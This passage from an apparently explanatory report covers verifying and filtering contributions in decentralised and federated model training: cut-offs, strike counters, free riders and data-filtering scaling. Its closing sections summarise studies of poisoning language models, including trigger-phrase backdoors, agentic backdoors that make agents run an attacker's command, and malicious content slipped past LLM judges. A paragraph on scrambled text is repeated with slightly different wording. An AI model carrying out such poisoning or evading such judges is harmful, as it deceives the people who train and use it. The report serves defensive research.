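Another approach tolerates small differences. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which deals with running finished models on strangers' machines, cites a scheme called TOPLOC for checking the outputs. TOPLOC uses locality-sensitive hashing, which produces fingerprints that tend to stay the same or similar when the input changes slightly.

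Recomputation can show that a peer followed its instructions, but not that the instructions were good. Lidin and colleagues point out that a peer might send a better update by using more data than the organiser asked for. A check for an exact match would reject that update, whereas Gauntlet would probably reward the peer.

### Models split between contributors

Gauntlet requires every peer to hold the whole model. Other systems give each contributor only a few layers and pass its output to the next contributor. That output is an intermediate result that means little by itself, so its effect on the loss is harder to measure.

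*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025) describes such a system, also on Bittensor. In its predecessor, contributors trained complete models separately, and whoever trained the best one received the whole reward. This encouraged contributors to keep their models to themselves, and each needed enough memory for a full model.

IOTA pays contributors for each piece of work. A validator secretly follows a randomly chosen contributor, repeats its computations, and compares the two sets of results using cosine similarity, which allows for small differences. If the results match, the contributor earns a fixed number of credits for each batch it has taken through the backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients. The credits expire after a set time, so contributors have to keep working to keep earning.

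If credits last 10 hours and the system issues new ones every half hour, a contributor's income depends on up to 20 checks, which reduces the effect of luck. A shorter expiry time would make income less stable, but a longer one would let a bad contributor keep earning for longer.

IOTA also requires contributors to finish a minimum number of batches before the system merges their work. A contributor that falls even one batch short does not count in that merge.

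To find contributors who damage the results, Quinque and colleagues propose comparing the average loss of the examples that pass through each one. They test this in a simplified simulation with five layers and five contributors per layer, where the normal loss is 4.5 and a bad contributor raises it by 10%. With a single bad contributor, the averages would be:

| Contributor | Average loss |
|---|---|
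| The bad contributor | 4.95 |
| Others in the same layer | 4.50 |
| Contributors in other layers | 4.59 |

Contributors in other layers look slightly worse than normal because a fifth of their examples pass through the bad contributor. Those in the same layer as the bad contributor never share an example with it, so they look better by comparison. The simulation assumes that bad contributors don't cooperate across layers. The first release of IOTA did not include the method.

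*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) argues that random recomputation is too slow for split models because some attacks ruin training within a few steps. It places trusted verifiers between the layers to check every intermediate result. The verifiers measure how far each new result is from a running average of past results. They flag a result if its distance is unusual compared with those of recent honest results, and adjust the cut-off to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

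A result that exceeds the cut-off a hundredfold leads to an immediate ban. Otherwise a contributor is out after five violations, but 100 clean steps in a row erase one. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal here. At 1% per step, an honest contributor would get a violation every 100 steps on average but would need about 173 steps to erase one, so it would eventually be banned. At 0.5%, it would get one every 200 steps and erase one in about 130. (This assumes that false alarms are independent and that the count of clean steps restarts after each erasure.)

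Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on as many as 176 machines. Their method caught strong attacks more often than weak ones. Weak attacks sometimes got through but did less damage. The method needs an initial period with only honest contributors, and it assumes that honest machines run the first and last layers.

### Open runs in 2026

The Agora run relied more on admission rules and less on scores. It trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters, split into seven stages, mostly on consumer GPUs. According to Avraham and colleagues, a central gatekeeper verified each newcomer's software, and contributors also needed a fast enough connection. They could join only the middle stages, and machines run by the organiser, a company called Pluralis, did all the averaging.

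After a contributor was admitted, its weight in the average depended on how many examples it had processed, not on how much it had improved the model. A contributor's own software shut it down if it failed two of the last three rounds of averaging, because its copy of the model would otherwise drift away from the others. This rule handles unreliable machines well, but a contributor who altered the software could presumably disable it, so keeping out such contributors depends largely on the check at admission.

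The training loss stayed close to that of a conventional run. As with Covenant-72B, this is evidence that the system works with slow and unreliable machines, but not that it can withstand a determined attack.

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists another open run, in September 2026, that trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens to test a new design. In the May run, coordinating programs called trainers carried the data between stages, but contributors now pass it directly to each other. Dolatabadi and colleagues had proposed adding their verifiers to the trainers, so a run with the new design would have to put them elsewhere.

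## Choosing the cut-off

Someone has to choose the cut-off for any score. Gauntlet sets a limit of 3 on how far a peer's copy of the model may lag, and FineWeb-Edu requires a minimum grade of 3. A stricter cut-off rejects more harmful contributions but also more legitimate ones, unless the scores separate the two groups completely.

### Why most rejections can be mistakes

Suppose 1,000 contributions arrive and 20 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones and rejects 5% of the rest will reject 18 harmful contributions and 49 legitimate ones, so 73% of its rejections are mistakes.

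The mistakes dominate because legitimate contributions outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. If $\pi$ is the harmful share, $r$ the share of harmful contributions that the filter catches and $\alpha$ the share of legitimate ones that it rejects, then

$$\text{mistaken share of rejections} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{(1-\pi)\,\alpha + \pi r}$$

With 200 harmful contributions instead of 20, the same filter would reject 180 harmful and 40 legitimate ones, and only 18% of its rejections would be mistakes. Many poisoning experiments use 10% to 40% malicious contributors, so they overstate how trustworthy a filter's rejections would be where attackers are rare.

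Overall accuracy can mislead in a similar way. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of contributors that several filters classified correctly. One of them, FedDMC, got 70% to 80% right under most attacks. But if a fifth of the contributors are malicious, a filter that accepts everybody also gets 80% right.

### What each error costs

Let $A$ be the organiser's loss from accepting a harmful contribution and $R$ the organiser's loss from rejecting a legitimate one. Without a filter, the total loss over the 1,000 contributions is $20A$. With the filter, it is $2A + 49R$. The filter is worth having only if $A$ is more than about 2.7 times $R$.

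Now suppose a stricter cut-off catches 19 of the 20 harmful contributions but rejects 15% of the legitimate ones, or 147. It catches one more harmful contribution and rejects 98 more legitimate ones, so it is better only if $A$ is more than 98 times $R$. That may be the case for hidden behaviour in a model that diagnoses heart disease, but is unlikely to be for one more advertisement among billions of web pages.

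In general, the organiser should reject a contribution with score $s$ when

$$\frac{f_{\text{harmful}}(s)}{f_{\text{legitimate}}(s)} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,R}{\pi A}$$

where each $f$ is how common that score is in the group. If 2% of contributions are harmful and both errors cost the same, the right-hand side is 49, so the organiser should reject only scores that are more than 49 times as common among harmful contributions.

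Organisers can rarely apply this formula directly, because they don't know how many attackers there are or how they will score. They can more easily find out how honest contributors score, so several of the methods below try to control false rejections and accept whatever catch rate results.

### Repeated screening and strike counters

In federated learning, the filter may judge the same contributor hundreds of times. With a false-rejection rate of 1% per round and independent errors, the chance of at least one false rejection in 100 rounds is

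$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If a filter has a 5% chance of rejecting an honest contributor in each round, independently of other rounds, the chance of at least one rejection in 100 rounds is 99.4%. This does little harm if a rejected contributor misses only that round, but if rejections were permanent, the filter would exclude almost every honest contributor.

A strike counter therefore excludes a contributor only after several violations. The table shows the chance that an honest contributor is excluded under a one-strike rule and under a six-strike rule in which strikes never expire, again assuming independent errors.

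| False alarms per round | Rounds | One strike | Six strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 200 | 87% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 100 | 99.4% | 38% |
| 5% | 200 | almost 100% | 94% |

A limit of six strikes protects well when false alarms are rare and training is short. But permanent strikes add up, so a longer run needs a higher limit or a way to erase old strikes, such as SENTINEL's rule of removing one strike after 100 clean steps.

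*AntiFLipper* excludes a contributor after six strikes, which never expire. In its main tests, it found every attacker by round 18 and excluded no honest contributor. However, 40% of the contributors were attackers, and the data were only moderately uneven. *AntiFLipper* acknowledges that the rule can remove an honest contributor whose data stay unusual, because the filter's errors are then not independent. If the filter rejects hospital E's updates because E's patients are unusual, it will do so in every round, and E will be excluded after six.

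FedDMC replaces the count with a running average of past verdicts, which starts at 0.5:

$$S_{\text{new}} = a\,S_{\text{old}} + (1-a)\,v$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the filter flags the contributor this round and 0 if it doesn't. If $a$ is 0.8 and the system excludes anyone with a score above 0.5, a contributor with a long clean record is excluded only after being flagged four times in a row, and a single clean round then brings its score back below the limit. An honest contributor's score therefore recovers quickly, but so does the score of an attacker who strikes only occasionally.

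### Cut-offs from honest trial runs

If an organiser can arrange trial runs in which every contributor is honest, it can choose the false-rejection rate in advance. It collects the scores from those runs and sets the cut-off so that, say, only 2% of the contributions would be rejected. This cut-off is a quantile of the scores.

*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses honest trial runs to set the cut-off for a filter that looks for hidden behaviour. The server deliberately trains each contributor's model to do worse on ten clean images, measures how much the loss rises, and treats an unusually large rise as suspicious. In the honest trial runs, 2% of the scores were above 2.03, so 2.03 became the cut-off.

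In separate test runs, four of the 20 contributors were malicious. The filter rejected 95.2% of the malicious contributors and 1.65% of the honest ones, close to the planned 2%. About 6% of its rejections were therefore mistakes. If only 2% of the contributors had been malicious, 46% of its rejections would have been mistakes at the same rates.

The method needs many scores from honest contributions. With 50 scores, the most extreme one alone sets a 2% cut-off, and the true false-rejection rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 6%. With 1,000 independent scores, the likely range narrows to 1.3–2.8%.

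The trial runs also have to resemble the real one. Kim and colleagues reused all their settings, including the cut-off, with a different image collection and a different type of model. The planted behaviour worked 26% of the time, compared with 0.5% in the original experiment. It is unclear how much of the increase was due to the cut-off, since the other settings had not been adjusted for the new model either. The filter still did better than an older one that used 500 clean images, under which the planted behaviour worked 49% of the time.

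### Removing a fixed number

Some filters drop a fixed number of the worst-scoring contributors in each round, whatever their scores. Khan and colleagues chose this over a fixed threshold in *SABRE-FL*. Their detector examines numerical summaries of each contributor's images, and the server excludes the $m$ contributors whose summaries look most suspicious. The organiser has to know roughly how many contributors are malicious, but not what a normal score looks like.

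The number of malicious contributors varies from round to round. Suppose 20 of 100 contributors are malicious, and the server picks 10 at random each round and always removes two. Even if its scores ranked contributors perfectly, the server would reject at least one honest contributor in 36% of rounds, accept at least one malicious contributor in 32%, and make no errors in the remaining 32%.

### Bounds from probability theory

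A probability bound is a mathematical limit on how often something can happen, and an organiser can use one to set a cut-off without any trial runs. *LoMar* (2022) takes this approach. Its score $F$ compares how crowded the updates are around a contributor's $k$ nearest neighbours with how crowded they are around the contributor itself. As Mármol Campos and colleagues present it, the score of an honest contributor obeys

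$$P(F > \epsilon) \le \exp\left(-\frac{4\pi(\epsilon-1)^2(k+1)^2 h}{k(2k+\epsilon+1)^2V^2}\right)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the constant (about 3.14), and $h$ and $V$ describe how the method measures crowding. The organiser chooses an acceptable probability and solves for $\epsilon$.

The formula gives less protection than it seems to. LoMar never sets the cut-off above 1, and at 1 the exponent is zero, so the formula only limits the probability to at most 100%. The formula also limits the chance of a high score, but the method rejects contributors with low scores.

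Even a valid bound tends to produce a very lenient cut-off, because it has to hold for scores that follow almost any pattern. An organiser who knows only the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) must put the cut-off about 10 standard deviations below the mean to guarantee at most 1% false rejections. If the scores follow a bell curve, 2.3 standard deviations are enough.

### The robust z-score

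An ordinary z-score is the number of standard deviations between a value and the mean. One terrible update can distort both the mean and the standard deviation, so the robust version uses medians instead. Let $g_i$ be the improvement from update $i$ and $m$ the median improvement in the round. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance from $m$, and the score is

$$z_i = \frac{g_i - m}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

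In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is therefore 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by $1/0.6745 \approx 1.4826$ gives the standard deviation.

For example, if seven updates reduce the loss by −0.020, 0.006, 0.011, 0.012, 0.012, 0.013 and 0.014, the median is 0.012. The sorted distances from the median are 0, 0, 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.006 and 0.032, so the MAD is 0.001 and the divisor is 0.0014826.

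| Loss reduction | Distance from median | Robust z-score | Cut-off at −3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.020 | −0.032 | −21.58 | reject |
| 0.006 | −0.006 | −4.05 | reject |
| 0.011 | −0.001 | −0.67 | accept |
| 0.012 | 0 | 0 | accept |
| 0.012 | 0 | 0 | accept |
| 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.67 | accept |
| 0.014 | 0.002 | 1.35 | accept |

The first update makes the model worse, and the filter easily catches it. A filter using ordinary z-scores would have missed it, because the bad update inflates the standard deviation so much that its own score is only −2.4. With seven contributors, no ordinary z-score can fall below about −2.45, so a cut-off of −3.5 would never reject an update.

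But the robust filter also rejects the second update, even though it improves the model. The filter rejects it because its improvement is half as large as the others, which happened to be close together in that round. If the last five reductions had been 0.008, 0.012, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.017, the same update would have scored about −1 and passed.

A screening method from October 2026 uses this score. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, apply it to the change in accuracy on 1,000 test images and reject anything below −3.5. An update must also have a quality score of at least 0.55:

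$$D_i = \frac{1 + c_i}{2} \times e^{-\max(0,\; r_i - 1.5)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the cosine between the update and the median update, and $r_i$ is the update's size divided by the median size. For an update of normal size, the rule requires a cosine of at least 0.1. In the earlier example with two parameters, hospital E would get 0.48 and fail, while the free rider F would get 0.60 and pass.

Shrestha and Joshi fixed both cut-offs in advance and did not test how much the results depend on them. Their simulation used handwritten digits and 50 contributors, 10 of whom took part in each round.

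| | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates kept |
|---|---|---|
| No attackers, moderately uneven data | – | 89.9% |
| 20% attackers, moderately uneven data | 95.8% | 90.3% |
| 20% attackers, severely uneven data | 88.6% | 76.9% |

If honest scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off of −3.5 would reject about one honest update in 4,300. But the two rules together rejected one update in ten even when there were no attackers. With severely uneven data, slightly more than half of rejections were mistakes, even though a fifth of contributors were malicious. If only 2% were malicious, and honest and malicious updates were each rejected at the same rates as before, 93% of rejections would be mistakes.

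These numbers are a good reason to test several cut-offs before choosing one. An organiser could plot both error rates for cut-offs between, say, −2 and −8 and see how many more attackers they would catch for each extra false rejection.

### How much training data to keep

For language model data, the best cut-off also depends on the available computing power. A strict filter leaves better text but less of it. A model that trains on 10 trillion tokens would go through FineWeb-Edu nearly eight times, but only about twice through the larger collection left by a cut-off of 2. The model learns less from each repetition, so at some point new text of lower quality becomes more useful than good text it has already trained on many times.

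Goyal, Maini and colleagues argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) that developers using earlier methods ranked the examples and then picked a threshold without considering how long the model would train.

Mizrahi and colleagues measured the effect for language models in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They ranked web pages by similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of the text. The best share was 3% for a training run of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations and 30% for one of $10^{23}$. As a rough formula for $C$ operations,

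$$\text{best percentage to keep} = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

A run with 16 times as much computing should therefore keep twice as large a share. The trend appeared even though no model had to repeat any text, so repetition alone can't explain it. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn more from noisy but varied pages.

The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only four shares to choose from and the results for the largest runs rely partly on extrapolation. Nait Saada and colleagues ran similar experiments with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear trend once they took random variation into account. They suspect the extrapolation explains the difference.

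Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filtering when computing power is practically unlimited. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Then they trained models of many sizes on each version for as long as it helped. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best with no filter.

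Large models tolerated even documents whose words the researchers had put in random order. A model with 330 million parameters ended up better with these documents added than without them, except at the largest amount, eight times the size of the sample, where it had not caught up when training stopped. Scrambled text still shows which words occur together, and a large model can apparently learn from that without learning the random word order.

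A model with 330 million parameters still ended up better when trained with the scrambled documents than without them, except with the largest amount of scrambled text, where it had not caught up with the model trained without any when training stopped. Scrambled text still shows which words occur together, and a large model can apparently learn from that without copying the scrambled word order.

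Mohri and colleagues estimate that the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat one of the standard filtered versions only at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. They expect filters to remain important wherever computing is the main constraint. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared datasets at realistic computing budgets and found that up to ten passes over strictly filtered text can beat a single pass over a collection ten times as large.

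These results don't justify ending filtering for poisoning, because the junk in these experiments was accidental or random. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough false statements in otherwise normal text would mislead a model of any size.

### Why cut-offs go stale

A cut-off that works early in training may be wrong later, because loss reductions and honest updates both shrink as the model improves. A fixed minimum loss reduction therefore becomes stricter, while a fixed limit on update size becomes more lenient.

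Relative cut-offs adjust to the shrinking scores but can become too strict late in training, when honest updates may differ by only one or two correct answers on Shrestha and Joshi's 1,000 test images. If the MAD is one image, an update that gets six fewer images right than the median scores −4.05 and fails. Early in training, when the MAD might be 20 images, an update could get 100 fewer right than the median and still pass.

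Excluding contributors can also change how strict a fixed cut-off is. With 100 contributors, *AntiFLipper*'s fixed trust cut-off starts at 1/20 of an equal share. After the server excludes 40 of them, an equal share is larger, so the same cut-off is only 1/33 of it.

One remedy is to recalculate the cut-off regularly. *FedFiTS* (Kahenga, Bagula and colleagues, 2025), a system designed for healthcare, multiplies the current average score by $1 - \beta$, where $\beta$ is a small margin. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 and a margin of 0.1, the average is 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.63, so the contributor with 0.4 has to wait until the next evaluation. Halving every score would also halve the cut-off, so the same contributors would be selected. The server evaluates everyone again after the selected contributors have trained together for several rounds, or sooner if their performance keeps falling.

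This formula works only for positive scores. If the average were −0.010, a margin of 0.1 would put the cut-off at −0.009, which is stricter than the average instead of more lenient.

If the server frequently recalculates the cut-off from live scores, contributors who stay just inside it can shift it a little each time. Using fresh trial runs with known honest contributors instead avoids this but takes time and computing power.

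### Alternatives to rejection

An organiser who is unsure about a contribution can give it less weight. Shrestha and Joshi compared their screening method with a version that accepts every update and only weights it by trust. The table shows the final model's accuracy with 20% attackers.

| Method | Moderately uneven data | Severely uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% | 89.4% |
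| Trust weights only | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Trust weights, screening and trimming | 98.4% | 95.3% |

Using trust weights alone worked at least as well as the full method, even though it let in every malicious update. The difference in the last column is smaller than the typical variation between runs, and trimming may account for part of it. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that rejecting updates made the model more accurate.

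Shrestha and Joshi emphasise that rejection also keeps malicious contributors from gaining any reward or good reputation that acceptance brings. A malicious contributor accepted with a tiny weight would still collect them. An organiser could avoid this by paying in proportion to the weight.

Low weights also fail against very long updates. An update 30 times the normal length with a weight of 0.1 still has three times the influence of a normal one. Shrinking long updates solves that problem but doesn't change their direction, so shrinking and low weights work best together. SignGuard, another filter that Mármol Campos and colleagues tested, rejects updates whose length is far from the median and shrinks the remaining long ones to the median length. About half of honest updates are longer than the median, so SignGuard shortens many of them.

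A filter can also pass doubtful cases to a person. In the example with 1,000 contributions, reviewers would check the 67 that the filter flagged, of which 49 were legitimate and 18 harmful. If they judge 90% of each kind correctly, they restore 44 legitimate contributions, which reduces false rejections to five. They also let through about two harmful ones, which raises false acceptances from two to about four. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take about 17 hours.

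Human review suits training examples, which people can read or look at. Nobody can judge an update by reading its millions of numbers, but the organiser of a small group can telephone the contributor. By calling hospital E, the organiser would quickly learn that it treats young patients with inherited heart disease. Until then, the server could put E on probation, scoring its updates but keeping them out of the shared model. Shrestha and Joshi suggest something similar as an alternative to a single permanent threshold.

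## How contributors raise their scores without helping the model

A cut-off acts only on the score, and no score measures everything that matters about a contribution. A loss test doesn't show who computed an update, and a check of final answers doesn't cover the reasoning that led to them. Contributors who notice such a gap can collect credit they haven't earned or get harmful contributions past the filter.

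### Credit without work

Hospital F is a free rider that sends back the old parameters with a little noise, and a loss test gives it a score near zero. But a free rider that copies someone else's good update scores as well as the contributor who computed it.

Simple copying is fairly easy to prevent. Each contributor first publishes a digital fingerprint of its update, and nobody reveals an update until all the fingerprints are in. This adds one exchange of messages per round. But a free rider may not need anyone else's update. In federated learning, the server sends out a new shared model every round, so every contributor can see which way the model is moving.

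Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed in *ACE* how much credit a contributor can gain from this information. In their experiments, a contributor with poor data skipped most of its training and instead sent an estimate of the shared model's next change. For a small image model, the estimate took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for real training.

The main experiments used 10 contributors, three image datasets, 60 rounds and five scoring methods. Two methods compare each update with the shared model, and the other three, including a leave-one-out score and a Shapley score, use validation data. The dishonest contributor was the one that scored lowest when everybody was honest. In one test it rose from last place to second. In another, where contributors held very different amounts of data, its share of the total score rose from 4.5% to 19.6%. If the organiser divided $10,000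 in proportion to the scores, its payment would rise from $450 to $1,960 at the expense of the other nine.

Compared with honest training, the finished model lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. In some tests it gained almost 4, because the free rider's poor data no longer affected it. But each test had only one free rider. If all 10 contributors sent estimates, the model would receive no new information.

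Xu and colleagues then tried six countermeasures, one of which was to flag a contributor at random. Random flagging would catch the free rider in about six of the 60 rounds, but the other five, which include Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, caught it in at most two. Four of those five flag updates that differ from the rest, while FoolsGold flags contributors whose updates have been suspiciously similar over time. The estimated updates were not unusual enough for the first four to flag, or similar enough for FoolsGold.

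A better countermeasure is to check the work itself, either by testing each update on the data assigned to the contributor, as Gauntlet does, or by repeating some of the computation. Both checks take computing power and require the organiser to know which data the contributor trained on, so they suit open training runs. A group of hospitals training on private patient records would have to rely on contracts and occasional audits.

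Duplicate identities cause a different problem, because many filters count contributors. If hospital F registers five extra accounts, it controls six of 11 accounts, and any rule that relies on an honest majority now protects F. A size limit also becomes much less effective, because each account gets its own allowance.

FoolsGold was designed to detect such groups by their similarity, but honest contributors with similar data can also look like duplicates. In the example with two parameters, the updates from general hospitals A and D have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Checking legal identities works well for six hospitals, but it would end anonymous participation in an open run. One owner could also still control several registered companies.

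Deposits let contributors stay anonymous, but they deter false accounts only if they exceed what such an account can earn. If a false account earns $10 per round and lasts 20 rounds before the organiser removes it and keeps its deposit, the deposit must exceed $200 to make the account unprofitable, and every honest newcomer has to put up the same amount.

### Correct answers with unwanted contents

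In some open runs, contributors exchange written answers instead of updates. Each participant's model answers questions, and all participants then train on the pooled answers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied this arrangement with a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An answer earns a reward $r$ of 1 if its format and final result are right, and 0 otherwise. The method then compares it with the other answers to the same question:

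$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If three of 12 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every word in a right answer more likely, in proportion to the answer's advantage. If one of the right answers has an advertisement in the middle of its reasoning, training makes the advertisement more likely too.

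Blagoev and colleagues trained three honest models together with one malicious participant, which supplied a quarter of the answers. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and worked on school mathematics or programming problems. The malicious answers earned full rewards but contained one of four kinds of unwanted content. The table shows how far this content spread to the honest models over 100 rounds, and whether two defences stopped it.

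| Unwanted content | Spread without a defence | Probability check | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | almost 100% | stopped it | stopped it |
| A false sum (2 + 2 = 5) | about 90% | failed | stopped it after about 50 rounds |
| An outside software library | over 50% | stopped it | stopped it |
| Needless length | answers more than doubled in length | failed | failed |

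For the probability check, each honest participant runs the answer through its own copy of the model and rejects it if any token is not among the 50 that the model ranks as most likely at that point. The check takes little compute, but it works only when everyone has the same model. It catches the irrelevant phrase, but a 5 after "2 + 2 =" can pass because it is a plausible continuation, though wrong. According to *Hail to the Thief*, a summary by Gensyn, the company where two of the researchers work, the check detected roughly 20% of the false sums.

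The judge is a separate language model that reads each answer and cancels the reward if it finds anything malicious. It works even when participants have different models, but it makes mistakes. The next table shows the share of answers that each of four versions of the judge accepted. The honest answers were good solutions from the original dataset.

| Judge | False sums accepted | Irrelevant phrases accepted | Honest answers accepted |
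|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, reasons first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion parameters, decides at once | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, reasons first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, reasons first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The first version, which Blagoev and colleagues used in their training experiments, rejects a quarter of the good answers, but if a quarter of all answers contain the irrelevant phrase, only 1.6% of the accepted ones do. With the second version, 23% of the accepted answers would contain it. The largest judge did best on false sums and honest answers, but it often treated the irrelevant phrase as harmless.

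Neither defence can do much about needlessly long answers, because the answers are correct and come from the trained model itself. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a maximum length for each kind of task, but such a limit cuts off honest answers to unusually hard questions, and a contributor can still pad an answer up to the limit. The malicious participants in these experiments did not try to get around the defences. Blagoev and colleagues warn that an attacker might find wording that misleads the judge.

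### Accurate but unfair models

A model can be accurate on average and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people, so a filter that measures only accuracy can accept an update that makes the model less fair. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk for lenders that train a model together.

They measure unfairness by the equal opportunity difference. Among people who deserve a positive decision, such as borrowers who would repay, it is the gap between the shares that the model approves in two groups. If the model approves 90% of such men and 70% of such women, the difference is 0.2. Each contributor calculates this score $F_k$ for its own model and reports it, and the server sets the contributor's weight to

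$$w_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

The constant $\eta$ is slightly above 1, so no contributor's weight falls to zero. With $\eta = 1.01$, a malicious contributor that scores 0.6 alongside two honest ones that each score 0.2 gets 20% of the weight. If the honest ones each score 0.7 instead, the malicious contributor gets 40%.

Both situations occurred in the experiments, which had three contributors, one of them malicious. On credit-card data from Taiwan, the malicious contributor could make its model noticeably less fair while keeping accuracy within 4 percentage points of normal. Fairis reduced that contributor's weight from an equal share of 33% to 20% in one test and 15% in a stronger one. On Adult, a dataset about Americans' incomes, the honest contributors' models were already so unfair that the malicious contributor kept a weight of 34%. Its weight fell only when the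 attack was so strong that it also lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, which an ordinary accuracy check would detect.

A lower weight did not reliably protect the honest contributors either. On the Taiwanese data, their models had a difference of 0.41 to 0.54, whichever weighting rule the server used.

The method also depends on honest reports. A contributor that reports a score of zero gets the highest possible weight, and a digital signature would prove only who sent the score. Trivedi and colleagues say they are working on spot checks and on proofs that the contributor calculated the score correctly. Even true reports can mislead. Suppose one bank approves every reliable borrower and another rejects them all. Each bank treats men and women alike, so each scores zero. If 99% of the reliable men apply to the first bank and 99% of the reliable women apply to the second, then 99% of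 the reliable men get a loan but only 1% of the reliable women do.

### Small amounts of harmful data

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the percentage of bad data, which organisers often report, can be the wrong measure. A filter that reduces bad data to a thousandth of a percent may therefore be less safe than it sounds.

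Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

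The phrase rarely appears in clean text, so adding more clean text probably does little to change how the model responds to it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

A limit on the percentage of poisoned tokens can be low enough to protect a small model but too high to protect a large one. If a filter limits poisoned tokens to 0.001% of the total, about 71 poisoned documents of average length could remain in the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model, fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed. About 1,550 could remain in the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest, six times as many as the attack needed.

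Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden use of software tools. The behaviour never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, but it was common from about 1,000. The number needed therefore depends on the behaviour and the model, and is not always 250.

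Clean data can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the second model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

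Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model could not separate the task from the name in the first set because the two always appeared together. The ordinary lists showed the same task without the name, so the model linked the German to the name. A filter that tested the 5,000 examples separately would have found nothing wrong. To find the effect, the organiser would have to train on the full mixture and happen to test the right name.

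The 250-document result comes from an experiment that planted gibberish, a conspicuous behaviour that is fairly easy to teach, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data. The researchers added theirs directly, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have passed a quality filter. If a filter caught 95% of such documents, an attacker would need to submit about 5,000 for 250 to get through.

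A more dangerous behaviour appears to need far more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models as software agents and tried to make them run an attacker's command when a certain signal appeared. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. With about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the training data), the attack on a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 93% of prompts with one kind of signal and 10.5% with another. With 2,500 documents, the attack using the second kind of signal succeeded on 1.4% of prompts.

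Later training on clean data did not remove the behaviour. The rate was 92% after the first of three further stages of clean training and 93% after the last. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning, since poisoned models averaged 58.5% and a clean one 58.3%.

Each detector of poisoned examples tends to work on only some kinds of poisoning. *RPP* (2026) compares several detectors on attacks originally designed for image classifiers. One detector, AC, catches 97.8% of the poisoned examples in one attack and wrongly flags 2.8% of the clean ones. In a second attack it catches 9.3% and flags 26.7% of the clean ones, which is worse than deleting examples at random. Another detector, ASSET, catches 92.1% in the second attack but only 52.9% in a third. If an organiser ran both detectors and their false alarms were independent, together they would reject about 30% of the clean examples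 in the second attack.

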